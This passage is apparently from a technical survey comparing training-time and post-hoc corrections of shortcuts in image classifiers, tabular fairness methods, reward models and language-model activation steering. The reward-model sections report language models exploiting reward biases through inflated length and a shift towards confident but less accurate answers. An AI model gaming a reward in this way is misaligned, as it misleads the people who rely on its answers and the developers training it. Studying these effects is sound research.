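The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but it does need class labels for the training photos and a validation set for choosing two similarity thresholds and two margins. PRISM and SEM need neither. The validation set in Li and colleagues' version of UrbanCars is balanced, which is unusually helpful for tuning. Like last-layer retraining, this method fits new weights on top of a frozen encoder, so its success isn't evidence for pure inference-time correction. The cosine result also needs replication, because the main table gives 81.2% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while a single run in the supplement gives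 66.1%.

The choice of encoder mattered about as much as the correction. On UrbanCars, a plain linear classifier on uncorrected features from DINOv3, a newer network, scored 80.6%, and the learned map raised this by only 3.2 points. DINOv3 was trained without text and has no text encoder, so methods that start from a description don't work with it.

### Cutting back a fine-tuning update

A user who has already fine-tuned a model and kept the original weights has another option. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edited the difference between the two sets of weights. They worked with language models, but the procedure needs only matrices. For each weight matrix, they computed the update Δ*W* = *W_fine-tuned* − *W_base* and split it by singular value decomposition:

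Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input direction *v_i* and writes to one output direction *u_i*, with strength *σ_i*. The method discards the weaker terms (the "tail") and adds the strongest ones back to the original weights. This changes the model's weights without fitting anything to data.

The experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER, and measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut helps and examples where it misleads. Truncation reduced the gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 model-dataset combinations, while accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping 5% to 20% of the terms worked best. The abstract claims a reduction of "up to 5×", but the largest reduction, 68%, is only about threefold.

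Sun and Troitskii call the method label-free, and the truncation itself needs no labels, but they chose the number of terms that worked best on evaluation data with balanced groups. A developer without such data would have to guess the number, so the reported gains are probably somewhat inflated.

Their controls do suggest that the order of the terms matters. Keeping the weakest terms instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap closed, and keeping random terms gave intermediate results. Training with LoRA, which restricts the update to a small number of terms from the start, did not produce the same combination of high accuracy and a small gap.

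They propose that fine-tuning stores broad patterns of the task in the strongest terms of the update and less consistent patterns, such as shortcuts, in the weaker ones. If so, truncation should no longer remove shortcuts selectively when fine-tuning has learned only the shortcut. To test this, they added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to no positive ones. On balanced test data, the fine-tuned model scored about 51%, compared with 88% before fine-tuning. Cutting the update to 5% of its terms restored accuracy to 87% and nearly closed the gap, but only by undoing the fine-tuning. On the four ordinary data sets, by contrast, the gap shrank while accuracy stayed close to the fine-tuned level.

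This outcome looks like a success because the original model was already good at judging reviews. If it had been poor at the task, truncation would have left the developer with a poor model. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement on the ordinary data sets may also come from moving back towards the original model. They have not directly examined what the discarded terms contain.

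## Tabular fairness: constraints in training or thresholds afterwards

In a table of loan applicants, sex or age usually has its own column, so it is easy to find, whereas a method for frozen image models has to find the shortcut inside a representation. Deleting the column often achieves little because other columns can predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, therefore proposed requiring equal error rates across demographic groups instead of restricting the model's inputs. A developer can pursue this with a constraint in training or with a separate threshold for each group afterwards.

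### What equal error rates require

Let *Y* be the true outcome (1 for an applicant who would repay), *Ŷ* the model's decision (1 for approval) and *A* the demographic group. Equalised odds requires

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

When *y* is 1, this probability is the true positive rate, the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay. When *y* is 0, it is the false positive rate, the approval rate among applicants who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the true positive rate to be equal across groups.

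In the cow and camel example, *A* would be the background. The background classifier violates equalised odds as badly as possible, while the shape classifier satisfies it, so removing the shortcut also equalises the error rates. With loans, it is possible to do one without the other.

### Two thresholds on one score

Under a fairness constraint, the developer minimises the average loss subject to a limit *r* on the difference in error rates between demographic groups. Exponentiated gradient reduction, one method for doing this, turns the task into a series of training problems in which some errors are weighted more heavily than others. The resulting classifier makes some of its decisions at random.

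Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and set a separate threshold on its score for each demographic group. An applicant is approved if their score exceeds their group's threshold. The thresholds are chosen on data that record both the outcome and the group. One threshold per group is enough to equalise true positive rates, but equalising false positive rates as well may require making some decisions at random.

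Suppose a lender's score gives each applicant's chance of repaying and is equally accurate for older and younger people.

| Chance of repaying | Older applicants | Of whom would repay | Younger applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 576 | 300 | 240 |
| 40% | 120 | 48 | 300 | 120 |
| 10% | 160 | 16 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 1,000 | 400 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with a chance above 50% and makes the right decision for 78.6% of applicants. Its true positive rate is 90% for older people (576 of 640) and 60% for younger people (240 of 400).

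Lowering the threshold for younger people to 30% approves 300 more of them, of whom 120 would repay and 180 would not. Their true positive rate rises to 90%, so the lender now satisfies equal opportunity. Accuracy falls from 78% to 72% among younger applicants and from 78.6% to 75.6% overall. The false positive rates also happen to match, at 40%.

The single threshold treats applicants with the same score alike, but its error rates are unequal. The two thresholds make error rates equal by using age directly, so an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying gets a loan if young but is refused one if old. Comparing error rates between groups therefore gives no evidence of whether a model relies on the demographic attribute.

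Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind. Their condition depends only on outcomes, decisions and demographic groups, and they prove that no test using only this information can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge differently. The recorded outcome can also be wrong. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. If minority patients have had less access to care, a model can satisfy equalised odds on cost while selecting minority patients only when they are sicker than the other patients.

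A fairness constraint sometimes removes a spurious correlation. If a data set leaves out many successful members of one demographic group, membership becomes linked to failure in a way that doesn't hold outside the data. Blum and Stangl proved that training under equalised odds can, under certain conditions, recover the best possible classifier from such data. In simulations, Akpinar and colleagues found that this took a lot of data. With smaller data sets and little to moderate under-representation, the constraint did no better than ordinary training. For some other simulated biases, the best classifier violates equalised odds, so the constraint can't recover it.

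### Thresholds on the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared the two approaches on five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, commuting time, health insurance, changes of address and employment. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, and the demographic attribute was race, with four groups. They repeated the five tasks with only the two largest groups and added a medical survey of about 49,000 people, making 11 comparisons.

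The researchers trained 1,000 models for each of 11 comparisons, or 11,000 in total. Each set of 1,000 covered 20 combinations of a base model with a fairness method or none, with 50 randomly chosen settings per combination. The base models included logistic regression, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Two of the fairness methods changed the data before training, and three put a constraint into training.

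Comparing such models is difficult because they usually differ in both accuracy and the size of the gap in error rates, and their base models are not equally strong. To make constrained and unconstrained models comparable, Cruz and Hardt reversed the correction, a step they call unprocessing. For each model, they chose the group thresholds on its score that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap. They then selected the model with the highest accuracy on validation data and reset its thresholds for each permitted gap *r*, in steps of 0.01.

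In all 11 comparisons, that one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every gap, within the margin of error. On the income task, unprocessing also brought the constrained models into the same range of accuracy and gap as the unconstrained ones. Their scores were therefore largely interchangeable, and the constraint had mainly changed the models' decision thresholds. Similarly, Izmailov and colleagues had found that group DRO brought little benefit on Waterbirds once every network had a new last layer.

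Finding thresholds was also much faster. It usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, while exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

Hardt helped to invent the threshold method, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he and Cruz searched extensively over settings for the competing methods, and their code is public. More importantly, on three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method applied before or during training, not from ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt reason that the method must have produced a better score, since unprocessing had removed the constraint. Their advice to threshold the best available model still holds, but on those tasks the best procedure combined an earlier fairness method with thresholds set afterwards.

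Some of the comparisons were also easy because there was little to correct. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five tasks and below 0.01 on two.

### When thresholds can't recover the evidence

The good results have a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the true probability of the outcome, choosing thresholds for it is nearly optimal under equalised odds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that when the score is not close to that probability, correction after training can be far from optimal.

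In their example, the outcome is 1 half of the time. The demographic attribute matches the outcome with probability 1 − *ε*, and another feature matches it with probability 1 − 2*ε*. If *ε* is 0.05, the attribute is right 95% of the time and the feature 90%. A classifier trained only to minimise errors will use the attribute alone, so its true positive rate is 100% in one demographic group and 0% in the other. The correction after training uses only this classifier's decision and the attribute. Because the two are identical, it can equalise the error rates only by ignoring both, which reduces accuracy to 50%. A classifier constrained during training would have used the other feature, which is 90% accurate and satisfies equalised odds. The same failure occurs for every *ε* between 0 and 1/4.

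This is the background classifier from the cow and camel example under another name, and the remedy is also familiar. Suppose the model reports probabilities instead of decisions:

| Demographic attribute | Other feature | Probability that the outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 32.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% |

With a threshold of 80% where the attribute is 1 and 20% where it is 0, the decisions follow the other feature exactly, and accuracy is 90%. This works because the probabilities still contain the evidence that the original decisions left out. However, Woodworth and colleagues show that adjusting thresholds fails again, even with a probability-like score, if the model can use only one feature. It then uses the attribute, and no threshold can recover the information in the other feature.

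Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, proved that under mild conditions, the best change to a classifier's inputs achieves both higher accuracy and a smaller gap than the most accurate correction to its outputs. But the output correction in their proof receives only the decision and the demographic group, while the input correction receives every feature. The classifier stays fixed in both cases. The theorem is therefore about how much information a correction has, and it offers little evidence on whether to change the training.

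### Why another comparison favoured training

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) tested 18 variants of 13 fairness methods in *Through the Data Management Lens*. Contrary to Cruz and Hardt, they found that corrections after training were on average 2–5% less accurate than methods applied before or during training that targeted the same fairness measure.

Differences between the base models probably explain little of this. Islam and colleagues used logistic regression for every method that needed a separate classifier, including all the corrections applied after training. Some of the constrained methods fit their own models, so differences may remain for those methods.

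A better explanation is that the methods are compared at different constraint levels. The threshold method normally enforces exact equality, while many training methods only approximate it. In the loan example, exact equality lowers accuracy by 3 points, but allowing a 10-point gap lowers it by only 2. An exact method would therefore look one point less accurate than an approximate one, even if both used identical scores.

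A third difference may matter more. Islam and colleagues describe their version of the Hardt method as adjusting yes-or-no decisions, whereas Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on scores. Without scores, a lender can't tell which refused applicants came closest to approval, so it has to change decisions at random. The table applies each rule to the loan example.

| Rule | True positive rate, older | True positive rate, younger | Accuracy |
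|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90% | 60% | 78.6% |
| Two thresholds, 10-point gap allowed | 90% | 80% | 76.6% |
| Two thresholds, exact equality | 90% | 90% | 75.6% |
| Decisions only, exact equality | 60% | 60% | 71.4% |

In the last row, the most accurate solution without scores is to refuse a third of the approved older applicants at random. It is 4.2 points less accurate than using two thresholds on the score, a difference as large as those Islam and colleagues reported. Missing scores could therefore have caused their result, though this doesn't prove that they did.

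Part of the disagreement may be real. Logistic regression is a restricted model, so its probabilities may be far from the true ones, and Woodworth and colleagues' theorem applies in that case. Cruz and Hardt's most accurate models all used gradient boosting on large tables. The studies also used different data. Islam and colleagues used the Adult income data, COMPAS and a German credit data set of 1,000 people, with 300 in the test set, where a difference of 2–5 points is 6 to 15 people. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS and the German data because of known errors in how they were collected or coded.

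Setting thresholds after training therefore looks at least as reliable as constraining the training itself when the model's score is strong and there is plenty of tabular data. Constrained training can do better if the model is weak or only its decisions are available.

### Chaining several interventions

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested whether fairness improves when a developer intervenes at several stages. It covered two methods that edit the data, four that change training and three that correct the output. It tested these nine methods alone and in 50 chains of two or three, on four data sets with logistic regression and default settings.

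Two steps gave better fairness scores than one in most comparisons, but one step did better in 44%. Three steps did no better than two on fairness and did worse on accuracy and related measures 75% of the time. These figures compare averages for one, two and three steps, so they don't show whether each chain of steps beat its best single step.

The rankings come closer to answering that. For seven of the eight fairness measures ranked, the best of all 60 options (including no intervention) was a chain, so it beat each of its own steps used alone. For instance, exponentiated gradient reduction followed by an equalised-odds correction had the smallest difference in false positive rates. But 50 of the 60 options were chains, so a chain would come first about as often if the order were random. One three-step chain also ranked first for the difference in false negative rates but last for giving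 similar people the same decision.

Interventions can narrow a gap without making anyone better off. On the Adult data, 13 interventions narrowed the difference between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed, but ten of them raised that share for men, women or both. Refusing older applicants at random in the loan example equalises the rates in the same way.

The theoretical case for combining the two methods in sequence is stronger than this evidence. Woodworth and colleagues propose training under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then correcting the decisions on the other half. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new people, and the remaining gap can grow with the complexity of the model. The correction sets only four probabilities, one for each combination of decision and demographic group, so it can reduce the gap without this problem.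 If the first step leaves a gap of *α*, removing it exactly adds at most *α* to the error rate. The two steps do different things, unlike dividing twice by the same bias-only model in natural language inference. But the first step is computationally intractable for most useful models, so developers can only approximate the procedure.

### Needing the demographic attribute for every decision

Like the separate thresholds for grass and sand, group thresholds require the attribute for every new case, so a lender that isn't allowed to collect or use it can't apply them. A model trained under a constraint can often work without the attribute.

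Using the sensitive attribute may be objectionable even where it is available. Islam and colleagues measured how often a decision changed when they altered only a person's sensitive attribute. Decisions changed more often with corrections after training. Several of the other methods avoided such changes simply by dropping the attribute from the model's inputs. However, corrections after training were more robust to errors in the training data.

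*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) offers a partial solution that corrects predictions using a privatised version of the attribute. The developer trains a predictor that doesn't take the attribute as input, then chooses a probability of approval for each combination of prediction and privatised attribute, so that error rates are equal across the true demographic groups. The lender no longer needs anyone's true attribute, but each applicant still has to supply the privatised one.

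## Reward models: removing the preference for long answers

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, whereas a lender's score leads to one decision about one applicant. The developers collect human judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train the reward model to score answers accordingly. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

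The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). Its predicted probability that the preferred answer *y_w* beats the rejected answer *y_l* is σ(*r*(*y_w*) − *r*(*y_l*)), where σ is the same function as in CF-VQA. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

Length becomes a shortcut because people often prefer the longer answer. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 comparisons for training, and the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of them. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on an ordinary reward model, which chose the better answer in 86.8% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 39.3% where it was shorter, which is worse than guessing.

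Unlike the pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds, extra length may come from content that makes an answer better, such as a proof step that a shorter answer leaves out. A correction should remove the preference for length itself and keep the credit for useful content.

### Separate heads for quality and length

ODIN, a training-time method, replaces the reward model's single output with two linear heads on the same representation. One produces a quality score *r_Q* and the other a length score *r_L*. The loss has three parts:

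- a ranking loss, which applies the usual formula to the sum *r_Q* + *r_L*;
- a length loss, |ρ(*r_Q*, length)| − ρ(*r_L*, length), where ρ is the correlation within a batch of answers;
- an orthogonality loss, |*W_Q* · *W_L*|, which pushes the weights of the two heads towards a right angle.

The length loss moves the part of the reward that correlates with length from the quality head to the length head. After training, the developer drops the length head and uses only *r_Q*, much as RUBi drops its question-only branch. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) had earlier used a similar method, training a small model alongside a larger one to capture the length bias.

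ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose only to 45.4%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of all test pairs, while the reported accuracies imply that the ordinary model chose it in about 78% and ODIN in about 73%. A reward model's scores can therefore have almost no correlation with length across all answers and still favor the longer answer within a pair.

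*ODIN* also compares its method with a penalty applied afterwards, which subtracts a constant amount per token from an ordinary reward model's score. All the models started from Vicuna-7B, a small open language model. The penalty improved the trade-off between answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, and length, but ODIN improved it more. In a small study with eight student raters, ODIN's answers beat those of models trained with the penalty in each of three comparisons at similar lengths. These results favour changing the training, although a constant penalty is a crude correction and the paper tested fewer settings for it. The comparison does not include the two methods combined.

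Training-time debiasing doesn't always remove this much. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of all the methods compared.

### Adding comparisons that break the link

Liu and colleagues' robust reward model (RRM) method changes the training data and needs no description of the shortcut. It pairs prompts with answers to other prompts to create new comparisons. An answer that belongs to the prompt wins over one that doesn't, and the two answers tie if neither belongs.

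For example, when the prompt is about eggs, a short answer about boiling an egg beats a long answer about tax returns. If one answer is about tax and the other is about trains, they tie, whatever their lengths. Length, bold type and stock opening phrases now occur about equally often in winning and losing answers.

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these data removes the causal effect of such features on the preference. That seems too strong, because the original comparisons remain in the training set, and among answers that fit the prompt, the longer one still wins more often. The added pairs may mainly teach the model to check whether an answer is relevant.

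The practical results are still good. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell by 4 points on reasoning.

The next table shows the results when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to improve the language model Gemma-2-9b-it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model trains on pairs of its own answers, ranked by the reward model. In best-of-64, the language model generates 64 answers and the reward model selects one. GPT-4 compares each result with a reference answer, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for GPT-4's own preference for long answers.

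| Reward model and use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Ordinary, best-of-64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best-of-64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |

RRM improves both win rates while shortening the answers. ODIN gives the shortest answers but lowers the raw win rate, possibly because the answers lose content or because GPT-4's ratings are biased toward longer ones. The tied comparisons contributed little, since RRM without them still reached 51.7% with DPO.

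Causal variants from 2025 generate new answers instead of reusing existing ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, which alters one aspect of an answer's quality at a time and trains the reward model to detect the difference. It also adds pairs labeled as ties, in which the answers differ mainly in features such as bullet points. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious features and Crome as strengthening the influence of intended ones. Unlike RRM's mismatched pairs, Crome's pairs can vary the quality of relevant answers.

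### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction after training is to subtract a constant penalty per token from the reward model's score. Suppose an answer of 400 tokens scores 3.1 and one of 200 tokens scores 2.8. At 0.002 per token, the corrected scores are 3.1 − 0.8 = 2.3 and 2.8 − 0.4 = 2.4, so the shorter answer now scores higher. With any penalty below 0.0015, the longer one would still score higher. The right penalty depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models.

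Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores alone. They assume each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. For every length in a batch of scored answers, they fit a line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight, and subtract the fitted value from the score. The method needs no human labels and processes 300,000 answers in about 30 seconds on one processor. It can also fit a curved relationship between length and score, which matters because *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that length bias is nonlinear.

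The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If they aren't, it subtracts real quality along with the bias. In the example, suppose 0.0012 of the 0.002 per token is bias and 0.0008 reflects useful detail. Subtracting only the bias gives 2.62 for the longer answer and 2.56 for the shorter one, so the longer answer should have won. The full subtraction over-corrects, and there is no way to tell from the scores alone, because the fitted line is the same whatever causes the slope.

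On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models. A constant penalty reduced it only to 0.209. Their main accuracy gain, 3.11 points, comes from applying a constant penalty and then the regression. No model lost more than about a point.

In theory, adding the penalty before the regression should not change the final scores, because it lowers every fitted slope by the same amount. But in a test where eight reward models ranked language models, adding the penalty made seven of the rankings more sensitive to instructions to be brief or detailed. For one reward model, this sensitivity rose from 9.0% to 25.6%. The versions with and without the penalty probably differed in some other setting, so the result is weak evidence about combining corrections.

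Huang and colleagues also trained two language models with DPO on the corrected scores. Compared with training on the original scores, this raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9b. The constant penalty was again competitive. These gains are not comparable with RRM's because the reward models and training data differ.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to testing both stages. It deletes the direction that separates long from short answers in the reward model's final representation, like the projections used on CLIP. In an older reward model with no training against length bias, this reduced the correlation with length from 0.611 to 0.067. Newer models had been trained against length bias and had over-corrected, preferring concise wrong answers. In one of them, the deletion raised the correlation from 0.267 to 0.305.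 That may partly repair the over-correction, but the correlation was already positive, so raising it may not have been an improvement. The older and newer models also differ in many ways besides this training. A proper test would compare each correction alone with both together in the same reward model, as Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues did for language inference.

### When the corrected score becomes a target

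In a classifier, a small remaining bias changes only the close decisions. A language model trained on a reward can change its answers to exploit that bias. Developers usually limit how far it may move from its starting point, with a constant *β* that sets the strength of the limit. The best policy under this limit gives each answer a probability

*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*),

where *π*₀ is the language model before this training.

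Suppose a correction leaves a bias of 0.0005 per token. An answer that is 200 tokens longer but no better then scores 0.1 higher. If *β* is 0.02, its probability relative to the shorter answer rises by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. Training may stop well before this point, but it would still favor the longer answer.

Recent experiments confirm that training amplifies an uncorrected bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's method, which rescales the rewards to discourage padding, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

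The evidence on bias that remains after a correction is less direct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied Huang and colleagues' regression and the deletion from *One Bias After Another* to five reward models. Each model then chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The table gives averages over the five models, using absolute values for correlations. AlpacaEval contains general instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

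| Measure | Original | Regression | Deleted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length across all prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.316 | 0.037 | not given |
| Correlation within each prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation within each prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of chosen answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The regression almost eliminates the overall correlation but slightly strengthens the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which is the one that affects which answer is chosen. A likely reason is that part of the overall slope comes from differences between prompts, as it would if prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive higher scores. Subtracting the whole slope then penalises length too much among answers to the same prompt. After the regression, the four newer reward models preferred shorter answers on AlpacaEval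 and longer ones on GSM8K.

The regression did limited damage: on AlpacaEval, the answers chosen after it won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those chosen before it, and the largest loss on GSM8K was 3.6 points, for one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues used a single setting for the regression, and Fein helped to develop the competing method, so the ranking of the two needs independent confirmation. Their result shows that a correction can succeed on its own test and still leave a bias that affects which answers are chosen, but it doesn't show a small bias growing large. In Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment, choosing among 64 answers instead of 8 did not make the chosen answers longer, with or without RRM.

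### Whether another shortcut takes over

On the UrbanCars photos, removing one shortcut could leave a model relying on another. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a similar effect by training Llama-3.2-3B with and without a length penalty, measured in reward points per 100 tokens. They used the same reward model throughout and four random seeds per setting. TriviaQA asks for free-form factual answers, while MMLU is multiple choice.

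| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence in answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure on the model shifted from giving longer answers to giving more confident ones. This is plausible because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

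But over-correction could explain much of the result. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because of a 256-token limit, so there was little to correct. The larger penalty made answers shorter than they were before training. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The 95% interval for the final accuracy was 29% to 52%. The experiment did not directly measure whether the language model's rewards came to depend more on confidence.

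A simplified model in the same paper separates the two explanations. In this model, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, all normally distributed. Removing the length term changes average confidence by −cov(length, confidence)/*β* and average quality by −cov(length, quality)/*β*, where cov is the covariance in the language model's original answers. Confidence therefore rises if longer answers are less confident, and quality falls if longer answers are better. This means the same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the test uses each answer's true quality.

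None of these experiments shows that removing length bias increases reliance on formatting. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure formatting in their training runs. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points by correcting for headings, lists and bold type, but that test can't show whether the length correction had increased reliance on formatting. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to rule out a new shortcut.

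Correcting several features at once may reduce the risk, but it adds complexity. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons to correct five kinds of bias together. Each has seven possible settings, so tuning covers 16,807 combinations. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any corrected reward model by using it to train, or select answers from, at least two different language models, then measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their correctness.

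## Language models: the same steering during fine-tuning or during generation

Developers can use activation steering to correct the language model itself instead of a reward model. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks an unwanted feature, then add, subtract or delete that direction while the model runs. They can do this during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) or when the model later generates text. Researchers can therefore compare the two stages using the same direction, much as the language inference experiments kept the same bias-only model.

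### Finding a direction and using it

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called its activation. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a common way to find the steering vector, or direction, for a trait such as flattery. The developer writes some prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and collects the model's replies. A second language model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The developer then averages the activations at one layer over each set of replies. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages.

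If *h* is an activation and *v* is the vector scaled to length 1, steering with strength *c* replaces *h* with *h* + *cv* or *h* − *cv*. Deletion uses the same projection as for CLIP's image representations. Suppose *h·v* is 3 for a flattering reply and 0.5 for a plain one. Subtracting with strength 2 leaves 1 and −1.5, so some flattery remains in the first reply while the second goes past zero. Deletion sets both values to 0.

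Some traits have no usable vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), this happened when a model refused to write examples of the trait or when steering had no measurable effect.

### Why adding a trait can teach less of it

Subtracting an unwanted direction during generation is easy to understand. It is less obvious why adding the direction during fine-tuning should help.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and 90% of the replies in the new training data are flattering. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's rate to 90%. If the developer adds the flattery vector throughout fine-tuning, and the vector alone raises the rate to 80%, changes to the weights add only the last 10 points. When the developer removes the vector, the rate falls to about 20%. The vector has much the same role as the question-only model in product-of-experts training.

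Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a formula for this:

change in the trait after training = *k*(*T*\* − *T_s*).

*T*\* is the level of the trait in the training data, *T_s* is the original model's level with the vector added, and *k* is the share of the change that remains when the vector is removed. In the example, *k* is 1 and the change is 90 − 80 = 10 points. If the vector raised the rate to 100%, the change would be −10 points and the model would end with less flattery than it started with.

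Wichers and colleagues developed the formula for prompts but note that it could also cover changes to activations. They tested it with GPT-4.1 mini on 32 combinations of traits, training data and prompts, and *k* was close to 1, or slightly lower for large changes. When the training replies were both playful and brief, a prompt asking for brevity let the model learn playfulness with almost none of the brevity. The experiments also showed a risk of over-correction. When the replies were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic too.

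### Persona vectors at both stages

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy (flattering agreement) and hallucination. Developers can subtract these vectors during generation or use preventative steering, which adds them during fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested both methods on three open models, using the same vectors and layers for both.

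Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised the trait's expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained after preventative steering at the highest strength tested (3), and how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

| Model | Trait in the data | Trait, strength 3 | Harmful requests met, no steering | Harmful requests met, strength 3 |
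|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Preventative steering therefore left much of the trait in place, and it had almost no effect on hallucination in Llama. If the formula above holds, adding the vector can't have made Llama hallucinate much more.

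Subtracting the vector during generation reduced every trait to below 6%. The text usually stayed coherent, although coherence fell to 40% when Tang and colleagues steered Llama strongly against hallucination. The comparison with preventative steering is skewed towards inference because they subtracted the vector from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. Subtraction therefore started from a trait level of at most 34%, whereas preventative steering had to prevent a rise to about 100%. A fair comparison would subtract the vector from the fine-tuned models.

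With preventative steering, coherence did not fall, and MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. Tang and colleagues did not measure MMLU accuracy for subtraction during generation, so we can't tell from their results which stage better preserves general ability.

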